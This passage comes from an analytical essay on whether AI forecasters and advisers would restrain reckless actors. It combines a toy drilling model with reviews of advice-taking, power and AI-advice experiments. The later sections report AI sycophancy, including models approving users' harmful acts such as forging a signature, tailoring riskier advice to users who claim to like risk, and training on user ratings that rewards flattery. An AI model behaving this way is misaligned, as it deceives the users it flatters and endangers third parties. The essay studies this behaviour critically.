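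A more accurate forecaster would also help. If it were right 90% of the time, a warning would raise the misjudging manager's estimate from 2% to about 15.5%, just above her limit, and she would stop. The indifferent manager would stop too. After a warning from this forecaster, the chance of cracked rock is 69%, so he would probably be paying a fine instead of banking a profit. For both of them, the chance of poisoning the aquifer would drop from 20% to 2%. (An indifferent manager who faced no fine at all would still drill, and so would the racing manager.)

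So better AI forecasts might restrain some reckless actors whose behavior mediocre forecasts wouldn't change, even if nobody's values change. But both managers would expect to gain only 0.1 from the better forecaster. Although the misjudging manager would actually gain 10, a small fee or an hour's inconvenience could deter her. Making such tools free and easy to use may therefore matter more for misjudging actors than for cautious ones, who have enough reason to pay for them.

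### Help with carrying out the plan

Now suppose the company can also get a tactical adviser, which reveals nothing about the rock but helps the company drill more efficiently, raising the well's yield from 10 to 12 if the rock is sound. By the true odds, the adviser is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to every manager who drills regardless. The misjudging manager expects slightly more, 1.96, because she is almost sure the well will succeed.

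The cautious manager gains nothing from the tactical adviser alone. With it, drilling would bring in −2.4 on average instead of −4, so she still would not drill. If she also has the forecaster, the adviser raises her expected payoff from 4 to 5.28.

Only the cautious manager would pay for the forecaster, and only the reckless managers would pay for tactical help by itself. Leong's and Drescher's predictions can therefore both be right, because Leong has in mind advice about whether to act, while much of Drescher's worry concerns advice about how to act. With the tactical adviser, the reckless managers' chance of disaster on this well stays at 20%, but they become richer and may spend the money on more wells.

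The two kinds of advice can also interfere with each other. The forecaster that was right 90% of the time could barely stop the misjudging and indifferent managers. If they also have the tactical adviser, success is worth 12, and both drill despite a warning. The margins are thin because of the numbers in the example, but in general a tool that raises the reward for success makes its user willing to accept more risk. Even the cautious manager would drill without any forecast if the tactical adviser made success worth more than 15. Anyone who relies on one chatbot for both kinds of advice will get both effects at once.

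### Choosing an adviser who agrees with you

In these examples every manager has access to the same advisers, but real people can choose whom to ask, and they often pick someone who shares their views. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that this can be rational, even if biased advice is no easier to get and no more pleasant to hear. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and explains that when a biased adviser unexpectedly recommends against his own bias, he alerts the leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

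Suppose the drilling company employs an engineer who loves drilling. He never warns against sound rock, and he warns against cracked rock only one time in four, when the cracks are too obvious to deny. If he warns them, the rock is certainly cracked, so even the misjudging and indifferent managers will stop. He lowers their chance of poisoning the aquifer from 20% to 15%. The neutral forecaster that was right 80% of the time didn't lower it at all, because they ignored its warnings.

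The enthusiastic engineer is useless to the cautious manager because, even after he approves a site, the chance that the rock is cracked is almost 16%, above her limit of about 14%. She would do better with a sceptic who approves half of the sound sites and none of the cracked ones. With him she would earn 4 on average, as much as with the neutral forecaster, and she would never poison the aquifer. Blackwell's theorem can't rank the forecaster and the engineer, since neither one's answers are a noisy version of the other's.

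A reckless leader surrounded by enthusiasts may therefore be easier to stop than he looks, and evidence that reckless people consult like-minded advisers doesn't show that they are avoiding bad news. But this depends on the enthusiasts speaking up when things are really bad, because an adviser who approves every plan gives the leader no useful information.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult two advisers. One shares the leader's aims but knows less, and the other knows more but has a stronger bias. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may first drop the like-minded adviser, because keeping both would make the expert less truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the expert and brings the like-minded adviser back. In this model, a leader who excludes the like-minded adviser may be trying to get more truthful advice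 from the expert, so it is risky to infer a leader's attitude to evidence from who advises them.

Advisers can also distort their advice because they want something approved. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares his boss's preferences among projects but ignores the value of what she could do instead of choosing any of them. If her alternative is moderately attractive, he recommends the project that looks better to her, even when a different one would be better for both of them. This could be a particular problem for cautious actors, because they seriously consider doing nothing, and an adviser who wants a project approved has to win them over. He can be frank with a boss who is certain to approve one project or another.

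### Yes-men and viziers

An adviser may agree with his boss because he depends on her. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how this can happen in a firm where nobody wants flattery. The boss needs to know whether a worker has put effort into finding something out. She can't observe the effort, but she can compare his report with her own opinion. If she rewards him when the two are close, he has a reason to report what he thinks she believes. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up performance pay to keep its workers honest.

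Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that firms can get both effort and truthful reports from a worker, and they design a contract that does this. If they are right, firms can avoid yes-men, but someone first has to notice the problem and write the contract. A boss who is sure of her own judgment will probably take her workers' agreement as a sign that all is well.

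The harm done by an adviser who always agrees with the manager depends on what the manager already believes. If the cautious manager's adviser confirms her expectation of trouble, she turns down every well and misses an average gain of 4, but the aquifer is safe. If the misjudging manager's adviser agrees with her, she drills every time and the town still faces a 20% risk. Cautious people therefore lose money when their advisers always agree with them, whereas the danger from reckless people's agreeable advisers falls mainly on others, and the same would be true of a sycophantic AI system.

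Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have a different explanation for why dictators get bad advice. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), they model a ruler choosing a chief minister, or vizier, whom enemies may invite to join a plot. A competent vizier is better at judging which plots would succeed, so he is more likely to betray the ruler when betrayal would work. A weak ruler therefore prefers someone mediocre and loyal, even if he wants to hear the truth.

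Gehlbach, a political scientist who studies autocracy, credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off, and is working with two colleagues on a model in which the right-hand man can try to take power himself. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives another reason for a dictator to prefer incompetent subordinates. In his model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which affects the dictator's chance of surviving. Someone with good prospects elsewhere has less to lose if the dictator falls. These are all theoretical results. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a co-author of the viziers paper calls its model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but not for precise forecasts.

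If Egorov and Sonin's explanation is right, AI advisers could help autocrats more than democratic leaders. An AI can't take the throne itself, so a ruler who trusted that it wasn't secretly serving a rival could get competent advice without the danger that a competent vizier posed. A democratic leader would gain less because he could safely hire competent people all along. The effect would be weaker if the ruler distrusted a system built by a foreign company, and also because he would still need people to carry out his plans. It would be much smaller for rulers who get bad advice because they punish anyone who brings bad news, since they could just as easily ignore the AI.

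A group can also deceive itself without flatterers. Good's proof assumes that people care only about what happens to them, but what they expect also affects how they feel now, and bad news makes them feel worse. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models people who get pleasure from hope and can choose how to interpret or remember public warnings. He finds that denial is contagious when it harms others. If an engineer's colleagues ignore a fault, the company's prospects get worse, so the truth becomes more painful for her to face and she is more tempted to ignore it too. For people like this, even free advice does some harm, and the most when the news is bad. They may turn down a forecaster that would be very valuable to them by the true odds, and the misjudging manager may have worked to keep believing that the risk is 2%.

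### Careful people buy more protection

The models predict that cautious people will seek out judgment aids more than reckless people will. Insurance offers some evidence about whether people behave this way, although insurance compensates people for harm and advice helps them prevent it.

The standard economic theory of insurance predicts that the riskiest people buy the most, because they expect to need it. In 1990 the economist David Hemenway proposed the reverse, which he called propitious selection. *Does Propitious Selection Explain Why Riskier People Buy Less Insurance?* recounts his argument that people who strongly dislike risk tend both to take precautions and to buy insurance. In *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (1992), he supported this with surveys in which drivers with liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive.

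Finkelstein and McGarry, in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), ran a more detailed test on long-term care insurance, using a survey of about 5,000 older Americans who were 78 on average in 1995. Eleven percent had this insurance, and 16% entered a nursing home in the next five years. People who always wore a seat belt were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be insured and 5.9 points less likely to enter a nursing home than those who didn't. People who had taken every preventive health measure on a list, such as flu shots and cancer screening, were 6.6 points more likely to be insured and 10.6 points less likely to enter a nursing home than those who had taken none.

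A general habit of caution probably explains part of the pattern, since wearing a seat belt doesn't keep people out of nursing homes. Health explains part of it too. When Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything insurers ask about on application forms, seat-belt wearers were still 2.9 percentage points more likely to be insured, but the difference in their risk of entering a nursing home shrank to 1.8 points lower, which could be due to chance. For preventive health measures, both differences shrank to 1.6 points and could be due to chance.

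The survey also asked people how likely they thought they were to enter a nursing home, and those who gave higher chances were more likely to be insured, as the standard theory predicts. These worried buyers roughly offset the careful ones, so overall the insured were no more likely to need care than similar people without insurance. Judgment aids could attract a similar mix of users, some who are careful about everything and others who suspect that a particular plan is dangerous, and an average across all users would hide both groups.

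Wealth mattered more than caution in whether people were insured. People in the richest quarter of the sample were 15 percentage points more likely to be insured than those in the poorest quarter. If the best AI forecasters stay expensive, wealth may be a better predictor of who uses them than attitude to risk.

Propitious selection isn't universal either. Finkelstein and McGarry cite evidence that in car insurance the people who most dislike risk are also the riskier drivers, which is hard to reconcile with Hemenway's survey. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry (2008) conclude that the link between wanting insurance and being likely to claim differs from one market to another. Nobody has measured the equivalent link for judgment aids. The comparison is also limited because people buy insurance mostly to protect themselves. A manager who wears a seat belt and insures his house may still be indifferent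 to harming others, and may be willing to drill through the town's aquifer.

### When protection invites risk

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car in front more closely. Economists study a form of this risk compensation called moral hazard, in which insurance makes a bad outcome more likely or more severe by reducing what it costs the insured person. Moral hazard is hard to separate from selection, since people who expect trouble also buy more insurance. Finkelstein and McGarry say that their own data can't fully distinguish the two.

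The cautious manager, who would not drill without advice, shows risk compensation when the forecaster leads her to drill. As long as it is as accurate as she thinks, the wells she would otherwise have missed justify the extra risk. But she can be worse off if she trusts it too much. Suppose she believes it is right 80% of the time when it is right only 60% of the time. She still expects to gain 4 from drilling, but her average gain is actually zero, and she has an 8% chance of poisoning the aquifer. If the forecaster is no better than a coin toss, she loses 2 on average and the chance of poisoning the aquifer is 10%.

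The indifferent and racing managers would drill with or without a forecaster, so a bad one would not make them more dangerous. In this example, an overrated forecaster causes harm only by affecting what the most careful manager does.

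## Experiments on power, confidence and taking advice from people

The misjudging manager in the drilling example reasoned correctly and still ignored the warnings. Real people also discount advice for reasons unrelated to probability theory. Psychologists have measured how much they discount it, mostly using advice from other people.

### Estimating twice

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees someone else's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that she closes:

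weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 400 kilometres, sees an advised estimate of 600 and settles on 480, she has moved 80 of a possible 200 kilometres, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.4. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

A score of 0.4 is about typical. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. They also found signs of publication bias, which suggest that the true average is lower. Two people who know equally little usually do best to average their guesses, so most people lose some accuracy by staying closer to their own first guess than to the advice.

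Participants' beliefs about the adviser mattered most. They gave advice a weight of 0.32 when the adviser sounded poor, 0.37 when the adviser was described neutrally and 0.48 when the adviser sounded expert. Once Bailey and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, the advice's actual accuracy made no clear difference. When the adviser was described neutrally, participants gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain matters, such as stock forecasts, and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting aids, which deal mostly with uncertain matters.

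The average weight people give to advice can hide very different behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some experiments people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. Few adopted it completely. An average weight of 0.4 could come from ten people who each move 40% of the way towards the advice, or from six who don't move and four who move the whole way. If the advice is a warning about a dangerous plan, everyone in the first group might carry on slightly worried, while four people in the second group would stop.

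Nearly all of these experiments give participants advice whether they want it or not. Fewer than 5% of the studies that Bailey and colleagues collected looked at optional advice. This research is therefore much more informative about whether people heed advice than about whether they seek it.

### Four studies of power

People whose decisions endanger many others usually have some power, so it matters whether power makes people listen less. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) ran four studies to test this. They expected power to make people more confident in their own judgment, and that confidence to make them less interested in other people's.

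The first was a survey of 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. They rated their own power and confidence at work, and about four coworkers per person rated how open that person was to advice. People who reported more power took less advice, according to their coworkers, but the link was weak. The standardised effect was −0.12 (p = .03) after adjustment for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and how good a leader they thought the person was. The raw correlation was −0.09, which could be due to chance. Participants were also fairly junior, with an average age of 28.

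In the second study, 63 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities. They then saw answers that supposedly came from a fellow student but were correct to the nearest hundred dollars. Students who felt more powerful in their dealings with other people gave these answers less weight, with a standardised effect of −0.32. They were also more confident in their first answers. When See and colleagues added confidence to the analysis, the effect of power shrank to −0.17 and could be due to chance. This is what one would expect if feeling powerful led students to discount advice by making them more confident.

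The first two studies could not establish that power was the cause, so the other two manipulated it. In the third, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power (the high-power group), others about a time when they lacked it (the low-power group), and a control group described their recent meals. The advice was again almost perfect. The high-power group gave it a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the low-power group and 0.26 for the control group. Because the control group was close to the low-power group, the difference seems to come from feeling powerful rather than from feeling powerless. The high-power group was also more confident, although its first estimates were no more accurate.

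The fourth study repeated the tuition task with 126 students and a similar writing exercise. This time the advice was real answers from earlier students, some good and some bad, so See and colleagues could check whether ignoring it did harm. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19 and the low-power group 0.25 (p = .037).

The high-power group's final answers were wrong by $10,015 on average and the low-power group's by $8,748. See and colleagues conclude that power made people less accurate, but chance could plausibly explain a gap of this size (p = .086). A second comparison supports them better. If everyone had simply split the difference with the adviser, the two groups would have done about equally well, with average errors of $8,473 and $8,250. The high-power group did $1,542 worse than that and the low-power group only $498 worse (p = .013). (The paper gives the size of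 this effect as 0.45, but its own test statistic implies about 0.05, which is small.)

A small difference in weight can still change a decision. The misjudging manager puts the chance of cracked rock at 2% and will drill at any risk below about 14%. Suppose an adviser tells her the real figure is 50%. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.28, as the low-power group did in the third study, her estimate rises to about 15% and she stops. At the high-power group's weight of 0.19, it rises only to about 11% and she drills. Nobody knows whether people treat warnings about aquifers as they treat guesses about jars of coins, and a sufficiently lower figure from the adviser would not stop her at either weight.

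### Doubts about the evidence on power

*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports a stronger result from four experiments. Participants who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as heavily as advice from novices, partly because they felt competitive towards their advisers. When the researchers made them feel cooperative, these participants gave expert advice more weight again. This suggests that encouraging cooperation could make powerful people more receptive to advice.

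But journals have retracted other papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's authors, over problems with their data, though she denies falsifying any. Many Co-Authors, a record in which her collaborators state who handled the data in their joint work, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the experiments, but other researchers should repeat them before anyone relies on the result. Gino is not an author of See and colleagues' paper. She wrote at least five of the 53 articles in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, probably too few to change the average much.

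It is also unclear whether a few minutes of writing can make someone feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies (the researchers published their plans in advance). In the first two, standard methods, including the writing exercise, failed to change how powerful people felt. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) found that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, dislike the exercise, and that it worked less well there than an alternative.

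Other researchers have had more success. Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, asked 247 people to recall situations in which they had more or less power, and their reported sense of power changed as intended. See and colleagues' checks also showed a large difference, with average ratings of 6.9 and 3.5 on a nine-point scale in the third study. But See and colleagues asked participants how the situation or the essay had made them feel. Someone who has just described being in charge will probably answer "powerful", whether or not she felt that way while weighing the advice.

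Even when the exercise works, its effects on behaviour may not replicate. A well-known earlier finding was that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which failed.

Many of these experiments also lack a control group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64% compared a high-power group only with a low-power group, so readers can't tell which group changed. See and colleagues' fourth study has this weakness, so the claim that feeling powerful reduces listening rests mainly on their third.

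Together, the experiments make it plausible that power slightly reduces how much people listen to advice. The two studies without a writing exercise had results in the same direction, but one found a very weak link and the other had only 63 students.

### Confidence, contempt and responsibility

There is more direct evidence that confidence makes people listen less. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports one experiment in which people discounted advice less when they were less confident, and another in which they were more receptive when they trusted the adviser more. An adviser who wants to be heard could therefore give people a reason to doubt their own estimates or to trust the advice.

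*Making the Same Mistake All Over Again* (Chen, Crossland and Luo, 2015) examined overconfidence outside the laboratory, in companies that publish forecasts of their own earnings. When those forecasts turned out wrong, companies with overconfident chief executives did less to improve the next ones. These executives resemble the misjudging actor more closely than students guessing tuition fees do. They were also ignoring their own record, which should be harder to dismiss than a stranger's opinion.

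Kausel and colleagues (2015) found in *Too Arrogant for Their Own Good?* that narcissists dismiss advice because they think other people are incompetent, not because they are more confident in themselves. Making narcissists doubt their own estimates may therefore do little to make them take advice if they think even less of the adviser's estimates. They might take an AI adviser more seriously than a human one, or they might think it just as incompetent.

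Some people with power listen well. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, asked 49 supervisors whether they saw their power mainly as an opportunity or as a responsibility, and had their subordinates rate how well they took advice. Overall, supervisors who felt more powerful were rated no worse at taking advice. Feeling powerful was linked to taking less advice among those who saw power as an opportunity, but not among those who saw it as a responsibility.

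This result could easily be a fluke with so few supervisors, so De Wit and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 217 managers and other professionals in Chile and the Netherlands estimated the cost of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and a business degree. Before seeing an expert's figures, some wrote about a time when their power had felt like a responsibility and others about a time when it had given them opportunities. In the other experiment, participants took on a powerful role that the researchers described as either a responsibility or an opportunity, and a less powerful teammate advised them. In both, people who thought of power as a responsibility took more advice. They were no less confident than the rest but valued the advice more.

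The managers' results also cast doubt on the idea that powerful people don't listen. All of these managers had power at work and had just described it, yet Bailey and colleagues put the average weight of advice in that experiment at 0.40, almost the same as in their whole collection. That was lower than the 0.48 that people usually give to advisers who sound expert.

### From powerful people to reckless ones

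None of these studies measured recklessness, and powerful, confident people can be cautious. A fire chief, for example, may confidently use her authority to keep people out of a burning building. If power makes people discount advice, it affects cautious ministers and regulators as well as reckless ones. A regulator who wrongly believes a chemical is dangerous may ignore the evidence as stubbornly as a manufacturer who wrongly believes its product is safe.

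Power may also affect people differently. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies, led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey, which concludes that power strengthens whatever traits a leader already has. If so, power might make careful leaders more careful and rash leaders rasher, and its average effect across all powerful people would not describe either group.

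The evidence on confidence applies best to misjudging actors, many of whom underestimate a danger because they are too sure of themselves. It supports Leong's expectation that such people will be hard to reach. De Wit and colleagues' work may be relevant to indifferent actors, because they acknowledge that selfish people might be more likely both to see power as an opportunity and to ignore advice. That could explain the pattern among the supervisors, but not the results of the two experiments, in which the researchers assigned each participant a way of thinking about power. None of this research covers racing actors.

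There is a little evidence about who seeks advice. In another study, Kim and May asked 202 people to imagine buying photo software and to rate how likely they were to consult online reviews and how useful the reviews would be. People who felt they had power over others were less interested in the reviews, while people who felt free from others' control were more interested. Both effects were small and the purchase was imaginary, but the result suggests that people who feel independent and people who feel in charge of others may respond differently to free advice, although both would call themselves powerful.

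People may also listen more to advice when a decision matters to them. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, studied 49 contestants on a Norwegian television show who estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours. Contestants could win up to about $10,000 and could ask for advice three times per game, from family or friends, celebrities, or viewers in their home town. They tended to ask when more money was at stake, and gave the advice an average weight of 0.58, well above the usual laboratory figure. Contestants who had won more of the earlier rounds gave the advice less weight. The show differs from a laboratory in many ways besides the money. For example, the advisers were often in the studio, so the higher weight may partly reflect politeness. Taking the advice didn't help much, because it was hardly better than the contestants' own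 guesses.

The contestants risked only their own winnings, and a wrong answer in the laboratory tasks hurts nobody else. Someone indifferent to other people has as much reason as a considerate person to estimate the cow's distance correctly. These experiments therefore can't show whether indifferent and considerate people would respond differently to a warning that a plan will hurt someone else.

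## Experiments with AI advisers

People usually move about 40% of the way towards another person's advice, and those who feel powerful or confident may move less. Proud people may find it easier to agree with a chatbot than with a person, because a chatbot isn't a rival or a subordinate. But a chatbot also has no credentials and faces no consequences for bad advice, which gives people a reason to ignore it.

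### How much people listen

Early research conflicted on how readily people accept advice from algorithms. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake prefer human judgment even when the algorithm does better. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", after finding that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both papers predate chatbots that people could question and argue with.

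In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight people give to a language model's advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. Participants earned a bonus that depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, aggressive or conservative, and could revise their own.

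Four in five participants revised their initial judgment after seeing the AI's advice. Including those who didn't, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.41, very close to the 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of advice-taking. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning made no clear difference. The two AI models date from spring 2024, and people might listen more to current ones.

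Overconfident investors followed the AI's advice less. Twenty-seven percent of participants believed that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had one that did. Those who were wrong about this moved about 14% of the way to the AI's portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. Their changes were as large as other people's, but fewer of them followed the advice. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have rated their own portfolio more highly to justify having ignored the AI. The result still fits the misjudging actor, who sees little reason to take the advice.

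The advice changed how much risk people took. The yearly returns of participants who saw the aggressive portfolio varied by about 2.1 percentage points more than those of participants who saw the conservative one, but their returns were not clearly better relative to the risk they took. An AI adviser can therefore make the same person bolder or more careful, depending on what it recommends.

AI advice can also make people more confident. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who received AI advice gained more confidence in their own ability than those who received none. In another experiment, where people could choose whether to see the advice, those who declined it gained more confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that people became much more confident when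 they saw an AI's answers along with its confidence in them. Extra confidence can do harm if people's answers don't improve as much. For example, a manager who is already too sure of her plan could come away from a chat with the same plan and even fewer doubts.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

In national security, mistaken trust in an AI could get other people killed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

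In most rounds, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants switched 23% of the time overall. Their reliance on the AI varied with their score on an index of knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With other differences held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

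Participants who got every practice round right switched their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got every round wrong switched more than 25% of the time. Switching less isn't necessarily wiser, since some of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score to measure self-confidence, but it also measures skill. Someone who has just identified five aircraft correctly has good reason to trust her own judgment, so the result doesn't show that overconfident people ignore AI.

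A follow-up study suggests that people can be wary of AI without rejecting more of its correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials.

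The cadets worried more than the public about the dangers of AI but were also more enthusiastic about its benefits. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while that description made almost no difference to the public. An institution that trains its staff to consider how well a tool has been tested might get more from a judgment aid than one that trusts every tool equally.

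The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also already better at the task, although they still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The cadets were wary of AI specifically, and the experiment didn't measure how much they cared about harming other people, since mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy didn't kill anyone.

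### Bold advice for bold clients

Researchers have studied AI and people's attitudes to risk most closely in financial advice, although mostly by examining what AI systems recommend to different clients. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a finding by Rumpf and colleagues that AI advice responds about three times as strongly as human advice to clients' stated willingness to take risks. *One Size Fits None* (2026) also finds that this stated willingness dominates AI recommendations, which give too little weight to the client's age, income and need for ready cash.

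A good adviser would also ask how much the client can afford to lose. A man who says he loves risk but retires next year needs to be told that he has no time to recover from a crash. An AI that relies mainly on his stated taste for risk may give him a portfolio suited to a risk-tolerant 30-year-old. *One Size Fits None* adds that investors tend to overstate their tolerance for risk when markets are rising, which is when a warning could help them most.

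If AI systems behave the same way outside finance, their advice could make cautious users more cautious and reckless users more reckless. Following the client's wishes is easier to defend when only the client's savings are at stake. It would be much worse if a manager who told an AI that she was comfortable with risk got bolder advice about drilling through a town's aquifer. The financial studies don't show whether AI systems would also match their advice to the user's appetite for risk when other people bear that risk.

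Users may not notice bad advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted an AI adviser with an extroverted personality more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted adviser gave worse advice.

### Advisers that approve

AI systems also tend to approve of what their users have done or want to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved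 in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such approval in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

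On a seven-point scale, people who had chatted with the approving AI rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who had chatted with the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those with a disapproving adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with an approving one.

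People still preferred the adviser that approved. They rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. These results varied little with personality and background, so careful people are probably susceptible to flattery too.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so the groups may have differed partly because criticism made people more contrite. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The figures on how often people approve are also open to dispute because, as Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, most of the human answers came from Reddit, where people like to argue. Cheng and colleagues report that their results on the forum posts still hold when they use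 judgments from online workers instead.

In a fairer comparison, Maier and colleagues asked participants to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The AI affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of chats, while human advisers did so in 47%. Participants also found the AI more trustworthy and more convincing.

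But they gave similar amounts, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and chance could explain the differences. Flattery may therefore affect people's actions less than how they feel about those actions. However, an adviser that approves of whatever people already plan gives them no reason to change, so the result would look the same if the AI was depriving them of useful criticism. Hardly any of the human advisers criticised anyone either, so the experiment can't show what effect an honest critic would have had.

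When the researchers asked the AI directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. When it advised participants in conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the AI was accommodating the user's point of view. If so, a company could test an AI by itself, find its advice cautious, and still sell a product that gives bolder advice to people who want it.

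### When flattery sells

AI companies train their models partly on how much users like the answers. Cheng and colleagues argue that this rewards flattery, because people rate flattering answers more highly, and that companies have little reason to discourage flattery while it brings users back. A company that made its chatbot more critical could lose customers to more flattering competitors.

A flattering AI, like a human yes-man, would cost the cautious manager money, but it would endanger the town if it advised the misjudging manager. That manager could also tell her colleagues that she had taken expert advice.

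Reckless people could also keep asking AI systems until one approves. Suppose the rock is cracked and a manager consults three AI forecasters, each of which has a 20% chance of wrongly giving an all-clear. If their errors are independent and she drills as soon as any of them approves, the chance that she drills is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Real AI systems make many of the same mistakes, so asking several would raise the chance of an all-clear by less than this, but she could also reword the question until she got the answer she wanted.

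Some buyers will demand accuracy. An insurer that relies on overly optimistic flood forecasts will lose money, and it can check each forecast against the floods that follow. The pressure to flatter users is probably greater for general chatbots and one-off decisions, because a user who goes ahead with a plan seldom learns how the alternative would have turned out.

### Changing firmly held beliefs

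AI systems can also change people's minds when someone tells them to try. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. (The team has posted a correction to the study's data, and Costello and colleagues give the same 20% figure in its description.)

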